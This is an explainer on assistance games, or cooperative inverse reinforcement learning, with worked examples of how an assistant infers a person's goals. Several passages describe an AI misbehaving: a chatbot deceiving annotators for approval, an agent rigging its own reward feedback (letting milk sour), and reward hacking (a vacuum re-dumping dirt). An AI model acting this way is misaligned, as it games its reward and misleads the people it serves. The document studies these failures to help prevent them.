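# Assistance games: learning a person's reward function while acting on it

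## Background: three ways to give a machine its reward

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work towards the same goal when only the person knows what the goal is. The assistant has to infer the goal from what she does while also helping her. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to study how a machine could serve someone whose wishes nobody has written down, and when it would go wrong. Their papers mostly call the person "the human" and the assistant "the robot" or "the agent". The model was first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

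### A coffee-making assistant

The theory takes its vocabulary from the mathematics of decisions over time. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a coffee-making assistant, which can also illustrate these terms. Each morning, the assistant makes a person a drink. The state is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, such as which beans are left, whether there is milk, and what is already in the cup. Actions change the state, sometimes partly by chance. The reward is a number for each combination of state and action, high for a drink she enjoys and low for one she pours down the sink. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the assistant has observed so far. If the assistant can see the whole state, this is a Markov decision process, and solving it means finding the policy with the highest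 expected sum of rewards, where later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones.

Now suppose the assistant does not know whether she likes milk. Her taste is part of the state, because the reward depends on it, but the assistant cannot observe it directly. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The assistant has only indirect evidence, such as her asking for a latte on Monday and leaving half of it. In principle, the best action could depend on the entire history of such observations. A classic result shows that the assistant only needs to keep a belief, a probability distribution over the possibilities it cannot see, and update it after each observation. POMDPs are still very hard to solve, because a plan has to cover every possible sequence of observations, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the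 task.

### Writing the reward, fitting it, or leaving it open

In standard reinforcement learning, a designer first writes the reward function. An algorithm then tries out actions and adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. In a similar example from Hadfield-Menell, the coffee maker's owner writes down a ranking of drinks. To free up money for fancy brewing equipment, the machine starts buying black-market beans from producers who damage the environment, since nothing in the ranking counts against that. Each machine maximises the function its designer wrote, and a more capable machine would do so more thoroughly, so Hadfield-Menell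 expects such mistakes to do more harm as AI improves.

Two-stage reward learning fits the reward function to data instead of having a designer write it. People give feedback, one algorithm fits a reward function to it, and another then trains a policy to maximise that function. A familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in training chatbots. Annotators mark the better of two answers or give a thumbs-up. A model learns from these ratings to predict how much people will like an answer, and the chatbot is then trained to score well on those predictions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that this method has two weaknesses. The chatbot can deceive an annotator into approving an unhelpful answer, and training rewards it for doing so. It also gains little from asking the user what she meant, because each answer is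 scored on its own.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older relative of RLHF, works from behaviour instead of ratings. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in 2000 as finding the reward function a person is maximising, given a record of what she does. A machine that infers her reward function and then pursues it literally as its own would behave absurdly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a robot that studies a person's morning routine and ends up washing its own face and trying to drink the coffee. A simple fix is to have the machine maximise reward for the person.

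The other, more serious flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a new machine is learning from her will behave differently. She might explain the steps of making coffee, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try even if the first cup is undrinkable. None of this is an efficient way to make coffee, so an algorithm that assumes she is being efficient will infer the wrong reward.

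In an assistance game, the true reward function depends on a reward parameter θ, which the person knows and the assistant does not. Both receive the same reward, so the assistant has a reason to learn about θ, but only so far as knowing it would change what the assistant does for her. The assistant learns while it works, and it can ask her a question in the middle of the job if the answer is worth the interruption. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this also removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on her approval. They are right that the assistant gains nothing by fooling her into giving it higher ratings, but their argument leaves open whether it could still do well by controlling what she sees, a question discussed in the software-installation case.

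### Where the idea came from

The planning half of the model predates the name. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied what they called hidden-goal problems. A user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open on her computer. The assistant sees the world and her actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may pass. This is a special kind of POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, and it stays the same for the whole episode. Even with this restriction and a deterministic environment, finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof relies on a contrived user whose actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late, and approximate methods did well in practice. In the folder task,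 the assistant predicted which folder the user wanted and offered shortcuts. It saved users a good deal of work there and in two game-like tasks with human subjects.

Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment. Her behaviour depended on her goal and the state, but not on how the assistant interpreted it. For a new user, they started by assuming that she was close to rational and corrected the assumption as data came in. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the user a second player with her own policy. Since both players receive the same reward, she has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, though neither is part of the game's definition.

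Their paper ends with a general proposal that people should stop putting a specific purpose into a machine and should instead "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Such a machine would be uncertain about its objective from the start and would use human behaviour as evidence about it. The proposal is now closely linked with Russell, who co-wrote the paper and had been interested in learning rewards since the 1990s. Even the people who developed the theory disagree about how much this approach would help. On AXRP in 2021, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games first and foremost an analytical tool. He said that building a system of that time as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the available inference methods could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

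### The game, and one step of it

An assistance game consists of the following parts, in the notation of the 2016 paper with the letters changed to P for the person and A for the assistant:

- S, a set of world states s;
- A_P and A_A, the actions open to the person and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, a_P, a_A), the probability that the next state is s′ when the players take actions a_P and a_A in state s;
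- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- R(s, a_P, a_A; θ), the shared reward;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ together;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

Before play begins, a starting state and a θ are drawn at random from P₀. The person is told θ and the assistant is not, but both know P₀, so she knows what the assistant believes at the outset. θ stays the same throughout the game.

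At each time step, both players look at the current state (a clean cup, two kinds of bean, some milk) and pick an action. In the 2016 version, they pick simultaneously and see each other's choice afterwards. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person goes first, so the assistant can respond to her action within the same step. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_P, a_A; θ), but the assistant does not observe it. Its policy takes in only states and actions, because if it could see its reward after every cup, it would soon know θ without paying any attention to her. The world then moves to a new state according to T, and the assistant revises its belief about θ.

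The players' joint score is the expected sum of γᵗ R(sₜ, a_P,ₜ, a_A,ₜ; θ) over all time steps t. A best response is a policy that maximizes this score when the other player's policy is fixed. An optimal policy pair maximizes it over both policies together, giving the score the players could achieve if they had agreed on everything before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding such a pair reduces to solving one POMDP, in which the assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

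The definition assumes that there is only one person, that she knows exactly what she wants, and that what she wants never changes. Most of the literature keeps the assumption that she knows her own reward, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops it and studies someone who is still finding out what she likes by trying things.

### What the assistant can learn from one order

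To learn anything from the person's actions, the assistant needs a human model: an assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. The usual choice is that she is Boltzmann-rational. She chooses better options more often, but not always, with a probability proportional to exp(β × value of the option). The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. After seeing her take action a in state s, the assistant applies Bayes' rule:

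new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability of a in state s, if θ is true.

Suppose that θ has two possible values, "likes milk" and "likes it black", and that the drink she likes is worth 1 to her and the other 0. With β = 1.1 the human model has her ordering the drink she likes three times out of four. She orders a black coffee. If the assistant started out undecided, the two products are 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for black and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for milk, and dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.75 that she likes it black. If it started out 90% sure that she likes milk, the products are 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the belief in black comes to just 0.25. The same calculation for other values of β gives the assistant's belief in "likes it black" after one black order:

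| β in the human model | Belief was 0.5 before | Belief was 0.1 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she orders at random) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 (right 3 times in 4) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 (right 9 times in 10) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| very large (never wrong) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

What the assistant learns from the order also depends on its prior and its human model. An assistant with a belief of 0.25 that she prefers black coffee would expect a latte to please her more, and if it acts on that belief, it will serve her one against her explicit request. This is not always a fault. People do sometimes order badly, and Hadfield-Menell points out that a machine can only improve on its owner's choices if it sometimes departs from them. If she keeps ordering black coffee, and each order is independent evidence, the belief rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after the second order and to 0.75 after the third. In some games the person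 doesn't get that many chances. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a building task in which an assistant that starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape will build that shape whatever the person does.

More evidence corrects a bad prior, provided the prior gave the truth some probability, but it does not correct a bad model of the human. The same dissertation describes a person who likes rich, high-calorie drinks but keeps to a weekly calorie budget, so she occasionally orders something lighter. The machine's set Θ contains tastes in coffee but nothing about budgets, so it treats the light orders as mistakes. It becomes more confident of this with each week of data, and over time it stops making the lighter drinks. A similar problem arises when someone is trying out the menu because she does not yet know what she likes, but the assistant assumes she does and reads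 her experiments as preferences.

A machine can learn how the kitchen works from enough observations. But however long it watches a person, it can't learn what she wants unless it also assumes something about how her wants lead to her actions. If she makes a black coffee, she might prefer it black, have made a mistake, or be teaching the machine.

### Three meanings of "online"

Papers in this field often describe an assistant as learning "online", which roughly means that it learns while it acts. The exact meaning varies between papers, and some of the disagreements about whether an assistant can manipulate its own learning result from this difference.

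In most work on assistance games, the machine infers θ during play. Researchers compute its policy beforehand, with a model of the human built in, and the policy does not change afterwards. The machine's belief about θ changes instead, or whatever stands in for that belief in a neural network's memory. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, trained their Minecraft assistant with a simulated person and then had it help real people build houses it had never seen. The examples of the paperclips and building blocks, the kitchen assistant, the off switch, the software installation and the Minecraft houses are all online in this sense.

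*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent with one life, which learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. The agent in an assistance game does this too, but there the true reward function is given by θ, which is fixed before the first move. The paper starts instead from a learning process, defined as any rule that takes a complete history of actions and observations and returns probabilities for the candidate reward functions. The rule may track a fact about the world, but it doesn't have to. The career-advice case and the puzzles about cake, death and heroin belong to this setting.

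The remaining sense is repeated rounds of feedback and retraining, which is how companies run most deployed systems. Hadfield-Menell remarked on AXRP that people collect their training data, stop, and run a test only in academic settings. In practice, data keeps arriving and the developers keep adjusting the model. Chatbots that train on user feedback are an example.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models repeated play mathematically. In every round the person has a preference, possibly a new one, and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and this time it also sees the reward. The two players start without a common language and adjust their policies as they go. With the paper's algorithms, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would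 have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so that nothing the assistant does in round five can affect what she wants in round six. Real users' preferences may not be fixed this way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits to what the players can learn when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

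### When feedback becomes a target

Armstrong and colleagues raise a concern about agents that learn a reward from a person's feedback while acting. If the feedback determines what the agent will maximise, and the agent already takes this into account when choosing its actions, it has an incentive to influence the feedback. The feedback then becomes a less reliable guide to what the person wants.

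Suppose designers decide that after a month they will reward a coffee maker for making whichever drink its user has ordered most. Black coffee is easier to make well than a latte, so a machine that plans ahead can raise its expected reward by letting the milk go sour in the first week. At the end of the month, the record accurately shows that she ordered mostly black coffee, but she did so because the milk was sour. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when its expected result depends in this way on what the agent does, and influenceable when facts outside the agent's control do not determine the result.

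In an assistance game, the trick brings the assistant no reward. If she likes milk, θ reflects that, and a month of black coffee scores badly no matter how many she ordered. But this protection depends on the assistant treating her orders as evidence about preferences that were fixed before it arrived. A designer whose only data is her orders has to build that assumption in through the prior and the human model, and could get either wrong.

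## Paperclips and building blocks: how a person teaches and an assistant infers

One of the simplest assistance games has two moves. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person needs office supplies. She makes two items by hand while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes a much larger batch by itself, with those two items as its only evidence of what she wants.

### Paperclips and staples

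The reward parameter θ lies between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples. She can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. At the start it considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose she ignores the assistant and makes what she likes best. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Because it will get no more evidence, its best action is the one that would be best if θ equalled the mean of its belief, here 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth only 50, so it makes 90 staples.

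If θ is really 0.49, this is a bad outcome for her:

| She makes | Worth | The assistant makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, she loses 0.02 at once and gains 4.1 from the assistant's better choice.

Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. In effect she is choosing between 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ); 51 of each, worth 51; and 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. The first two options are worth the same when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and the last two when θ = 51/92, or about 0.554.

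An assistant that knows she does this should interpret her choices differently. If she makes two staples, it should now infer that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. If she makes one of each, it should infer that θ is around 0.5. Its best batches are still 90 staples in the first case and 50 of each in the second, so neither of them has a reason to change policy. The two policies are an equilibrium because each is a best response to the other.

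Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27, because most people are far enough from the middle that the assistant would have guessed right anyway. But an assistant that knew θ exactly would average just 69.28, so one well-chosen pair of items provides nearly all the useful information about θ.

### What the game proves

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person will give an expert demonstration, one that maximizes the reward from her own turn. The office-supplies game is a counterexample. If the assistant's policy is a best response to expert demonstrations, her best response to that policy may not be an expert demonstration. The game proves only that this can happen, so we can't infer from it how often teaching increases the total reward or by how much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still conclude that designers should expect experienced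 users to violate the assumption, even though the learning algorithm relies on it.

Their other main result is that an assistance game can be reduced to a POMDP. When two cooperating players each have private information, finding their best joint plan is usually far harder than solving a POMDP, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game the only private information is θ, which the person learns once, at the start. An imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see can therefore replace them. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule, such as "if you prefer staples, make two staples; otherwise make one of each". The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it faces an ordinary POMDP in which each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ.

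The coordinator can do anything a pair of policies could do. As in any POMDP, it can discard the history and keep only the current state and the belief about θ, which is why the belief is called a sufficient statistic.

We can't count on a real person to follow such a rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suggest that the solution might help in training people to teach. They also put off the problem that arises when several policy pairs are equally good and the two players settle on different ones.

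### Lessons on a grid

Teaching was also tested on a larger problem, in which a simulated machine moves around a grid. A simulated person steers it for the first half while the assistant watches. The assistant then takes over from a random square. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring how close the square is to a landmark that both players know. Only the person knows the weights, which can be negative.

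An expert demonstration heads for the best square and stays there, so the assistant learns where that square is but little else. The teaching demonstration instead picks the path with the highest value of

reward along the path − η × (squared distance between the path's features and the features the assistant would expect to see, given the true θ).

The number η sets how much she cares about teaching compared with immediate reward. In the illustrated example, the expert visits one good area, while the teacher visits two and so gives the assistant a much better picture of the whole map.

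The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random and measured regret, the reward the assistant loses by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true ones. According to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, teaching cut the regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. These are large effects, but both players were programs, and the teaching program was given the features the assistant would try to match, which a human teacher would have to guess.

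In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied how rational the assistant assumed the person to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, the person can't show it which value of θ is hers, because many values have the same best path. If it allows for some mistakes, it expects different mixtures of paths for different values of θ, and she can choose the path that best fits hers.

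In a simpler setting where the person tells the assistant what to do, Hadfield-Menell found that a very erratic person teaches the assistant slowly, because each order reveals little about what she wants. In the long run, though, the assistant helps her more than it would help a careful person, whose orders leave less room for improvement.

### Teaching and reading as a pair

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid assuming that the players are perfectly rational and agree on everything beforehand. They borrowed from psychologists' models of how people teach each other. A person acts pedagogically if she takes into account what the assistant will learn from her action. An assistant reads her pragmatically if it assumes she is doing this, much as a listener considers why a speaker chose particular words. A literal assistant assumes she acts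 as if the assistant already knew what she wanted.

In their model the person is Boltzmann-rational, but the values she compares include the effect of each action on the assistant's belief:

probability that she picks a_P ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_P, a_A; θ)).

Here Q is the total reward the two can expect if she takes action a_P, given the state s, the assistant's current belief b and its action a_A, which she sees before acting. The assistant uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule. This is circular, since the value of her action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions she finds valuable. A solution is a pair of mutually consistent rules, one for how she acts and one for how the assistant interprets her actions.

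In one example, a person in a kitchen wants soup, but the assistant thinks she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, and soup needs puréed tomatoes, which only the assistant can make. On her second turn she does nothing. She behaves the same way with both assistants, but the literal one fails to work out that she wants soup. The pragmatic one reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

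With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic person and pragmatic assistant made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a person who ignored the assistant's inferences and an assistant that read her choices literally. At β = 1, the person's choices were so noisy that neither pair did well (29% and 24%). Both players differ between the pairs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the person's teaching from that of the assistant's reading.

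A game can also have more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object seems natural, but pressing red for the blue object works just as well if both players expect it. If they expect different codes, the person gets the wrong object every time. Hadfield-Menell found that mismatched codes can also make performance arbitrarily bad in a game where the person is still learning what she likes, even though a shared code allows excellent performance.

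### A faster way to plan

Such games were slow to solve at first. In the POMDP with the coordinator, every option pairs an action for the assistant with a complete rule for what the person does under each recipe she might want. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of recipes. If she has three possible actions, there are 3³ = 27 rules for three recipes and 3⁶ = 729 for six.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the planner doesn't need to search through them. Their method is a form of dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. When the planner considers a plan for the assistant, it already knows how the assistant would follow up each of her possible actions and what each follow-up is worth. She knows θ and sees everything the assistant sees,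 so for each θ the planner can work out her best action directly:

value of a_P to her = Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a_P, a_A) × value of the assistant's follow-up to a_P from s′.

The method keeps that action and discards the rest. This reduces the number of options at each step from |A_P|^|Θ| × |A_A| to |A_A|, and the resulting policy is provably still optimal. The method also works when she isn't perfectly rational, as long as her choice probabilities follow a known rule based on these values, such as the Boltzmann rule.

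In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the time to find the best policy from 395 seconds to 0.11, making it about 3,500 times faster. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in a third of a second. Exact methods still can't solve large games.

The solutions included teaching that nobody had programmed. In one game she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the assistant starts by preparing meat, which both dishes need. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, even though this wastes a turn, because the soup also needs bread and preparing it would be ambiguous. Waiting therefore means a sandwich here, though it meant soup in the soup-or-salad kitchen. The meaning of an idle turn depends on what else she could have done, so the assistant can interpret it only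 if it has worked out the same alternatives.

### Two shapes and four blocks

A game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows what can go wrong when the assistant reads the person's move literally. The two players build one of two four-block shapes, starting with two blocks already stacked. The wide shape needs two more at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the assistant places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

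Let b be the assistant's initial belief that she wants the wide shape. A literal assistant expects her to build as though she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can start with either block, so she puts it at the side half the time. When the assistant sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

belief in the wide shape = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

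No other action gives the assistant a higher belief in the wide shape, and even this belief is below one half when b is less than 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and she wants the wide shape. If she puts her block at the side, the assistant's belief rises to only 0.33, and it puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, and it puts the last block at the side. Either way, she ends up with the tall shape. It doesn't help if the assistant assumes she is perfectly rational, because a perfectly rational person who wanted the tall shape would also put her block at the side half the time.

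The same thing can happen in other games when an action is right for more than one goal. If the action is one of k equally good choices for her real goal and one of m for the only alternative goal, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past this ceiling with four levels of reasoning, where H stands for the human and R for the robot:

| Level | Player | What the player assumes |
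|---|---|---|
| H0 | person | that she is working alone |
| R1 | assistant | that the person is H0 (the literal reading) |
| H2 | person | that the assistant is R1 and sometimes makes mistakes |
| R3 | assistant | that the person is H2 (the pragmatic reading) |

The mistakes at level H2 are what make this work. Take b = 0.2 again, and let R1 be Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. After a block at the side, R1 puts the last block at the side with a probability of 0.34. After a block on top, it wrongly puts another on top with a probability of 0.12. The H2 person can then expect these scores:

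| She wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

For a person working alone, the two placements were equally good. With R1 assisting, someone who wants the tall shape has a reason to put her block on top, since R1 is then less likely to spoil the shape. R3 accounts for this, so it infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, and completes it. If she is perfectly rational, this works from any prior that gives the wide shape a nonzero probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the R3 assistant corrigible for this reason, meaning that she can steer it towards any goal, which is different from letting her switch it off.

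For a person who makes mistakes, the prior still matters. In the example above, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.31 if her own β is 1, and to 0.71 if it is 5. The signal also weakens as the imagined R1 becomes more reliable. If R1 never made mistakes, it would build the tall shape whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer either placement. When R1's β is 5, the better placement's advantage for someone who wants the tall shape shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.07. For priors below 1/3, her own β has to grow exponentially with R1's to keep the signal clear.

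### When one round is enough

Four levels of reasoning are enough in any game that meets two conditions. First, every goal must have its own signal, meaning that the actions an H2 person would choose for one goal are never best for another. Second, the two players must be able to signal and still score as much as they would have if the assistant had known θ from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such games action-separable.

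This holds because R3 learns exactly what she wants from her first action, and from then on the two act with full knowledge. Her signal loses no reward, so they score as well as a pair that was fully informed from the start. No pair of policies can beat that score, so neither player can gain by deviating, and further levels of reasoning would not raise it. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

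Both conditions hold in the block game, but neither holds in the office-supplies game. There, the person makes one of each item for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92, so the assistant can't infer the exact value from that choice. Teaching can also lower her score. At θ = 0.49 she gets 51, while a fully informed pair would get 51.02. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac left games where several values of θ share a signal to future work, and tested their method only on the block game, in simulation.

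### If she isn't teaching

A pragmatic assistant can also read a lesson into an action that wasn't one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that this is the more dangerous mistake. They proved that in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs of players rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. a teaching person with a pragmatic assistant;
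2. a teaching person with a literal assistant;
3. a non-teaching person with a literal assistant;
4. a non-teaching person with a pragmatic assistant.

Each step follows from a definition. The pragmatic assistant's policy is the best response to a teaching person, so it does at least as well with her as the literal assistant's policy does. A teaching person does at least as well with a literal assistant as a non-teaching person does, since otherwise her teaching would serve no purpose. The literal assistant's policy is the best response to a non-teaching person, so it does at least as well with her as the pragmatic assistant's policy does.

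The block game illustrates the ranking. With b = 0.2, perfectly reliable players and goals drawn from the prior, the average scores are:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| She doesn't teach | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic assistant always builds the wide shape when the person wants it, but it also builds the wide shape when a person who isn't teaching wants the tall one and happens to start at the side.

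Which assistant to build depends on how many people teach, so the ranking doesn't settle it. In this game the pragmatic assistant has the higher average if more than half of them teach. If b is only 0.01, about 98% would have to. A misreading loses 2 points and a correction gains 2, but nearly everyone then wants the tall shape, so the assistant has far more chances to misread someone than to correct a wrong guess.

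To study real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. They moved through a grid with a goal and tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. Half of the participants just collected points. The other half knew that another person would learn the colours from their path, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan then had literal and pragmatic programs infer from the paths which colours were safe.

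As the theory predicts, the pragmatic program was less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal program was with people who were. More surprisingly, the pragmatic program did no better than the literal one even when people were trying to teach; its accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly so. One reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone who just collects points. In simulations, a mixture like this lowered the pragmatic program's accuracy by about ten percentage points, but it still beat the literal one. So real people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers couldn't identify.

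A more accurate model of the person may not solve this. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. It may predict clear-cut actions more accurately but assign the wrong probabilities to ambiguous ones, which the assistant most needs help interpreting.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game, where she can always get the tall shape from a pragmatic assistant by putting her block on top, and the wide one by putting it at the side. With a literal assistant and a low b, no action will get her the wide shape. But the ranking depends on average outcomes given how she actually behaves, not on what she could achieve. Someone who uses the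 assistant every day can learn how it interprets her actions. A first-time user may get the wrong shape before she finds out that the assistant treats her first block as a signal. The data from the 60 participants can't be used to settle this, because the participants never saw how the programs interpreted their paths.

In a small pilot study by Malik and colleagues, twelve participants, most with a technical background, cooked with two virtual assistants. They knew that one expected them to teach it and that the other would only observe. The first did clearly better with five possible recipes and about the same with fewer, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both. One said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either assistant.

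The same researchers also ran simulations in which they varied the person's behaviour and the assistant's assumptions separately. Here her behaviour mattered far more. A person who taught and made no mistakes got the right dish every time with three of the four assistants, including one that expected no teaching. A person who didn't teach got it about 70% of the time, or 40% if she also made mistakes, and no choice of assistant brought her close to the teacher's results. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion to put the effort into assistants that are easier to teach, even if that makes them simpler.

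## The kitchen assistant: one policy compared with two stages

A household assistant may have hours of useful work to do before it can find out what a person wants, and it can keep learning while it works. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, uses cooking examples to compare such an assistant with one that finishes learning before it starts work. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, said on the podcast TalkRL that the assistance-game model was not new and that the paper was meant to explain why he preferred it to the alternatives.

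In this comparison, the two-stage system has a learning module that passes its conclusion, possibly with probabilities attached, to a separate acting module. It differs from a single policy in what it does once it is running, not in how its developers trained it. Training on human feedback can produce either kind of system, so a chatbot trained on ratings might still learn to stop halfway through a task and ask its user a question.

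### Making the crust first

Suppose the assistant has to bake a pie for someone who is still at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. A sensible assistant makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants, and puts it in.

We can calculate the value of this plan using invented numbers. Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to her wanting apple, 0.3 to blueberry and 0.1 to cherry. The right pie gives her a reward of 10, and a wrong one gives her 4. In Shah's version, the assistant can't reach her at work. Here it can phone her, but interrupting her subtracts 3 from the reward, while a question at home subtracts only 1. If it starts baking only after she gets home, the pie is late, which subtracts 2.

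| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| bake an apple pie without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 |
| phone her, then bake | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| wait until she is home, ask, then bake | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| make the crust, ask when she is home, then fill it | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The assistant acts before asking its question only in the last plan. A system that must finish learning before it acts has to choose among the other three, and the best of them is to guess.

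People often suggested to Shah that the two modules could take turns, with ten steps of learning, ten of acting, and so on. He said this doesn't work either, because the modules still don't communicate. While the acting module is in charge, it plans as though no more learning will happen. Suppose it could add spice to the crust, which would make an apple pie worth 10.5 to someone who wants apple, but any other pie worth only 4. If it expects to use apples anyway, the spiced crust has an expected value of 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.9, compared with 7.6 for the plain one, so it adds the spice. When the learning module then asks about the filling, the answer is useless. A single policy takes the coming question into account, so it leaves the crust plain.

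*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses an extreme case, in which the assistant learns nothing about the reward until time t and then learns all of it. Until then, its best plan maximises the expected value of

Σ over i < t of γⁱ R(sᵢ; θ) + γᵗ V*(sₜ; θ),

where V*(sₜ; θ) is the most that an assistant who knew θ could earn from state sₜ onwards. The second term favours states from which many different goals are still achievable. Leaving out discounting and the cost of asking, it comes to 10 for the plain crust and 7.9 for the spiced one.

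### Questions that change the plan

Shah also imagines a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's reward function before doing anything. It asks what time she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. The first question is reasonable, but a module whose only job is to learn the reward function has no reason to prefer it, because all three questions are about that function. To pick out the useful questions, the module would need information about what the robot is likely to do, which the other module handles.

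A single policy can value a question by what the answer would do for its plans:

value of a question = expected value of the best plan after the answer − value of the best plan now.

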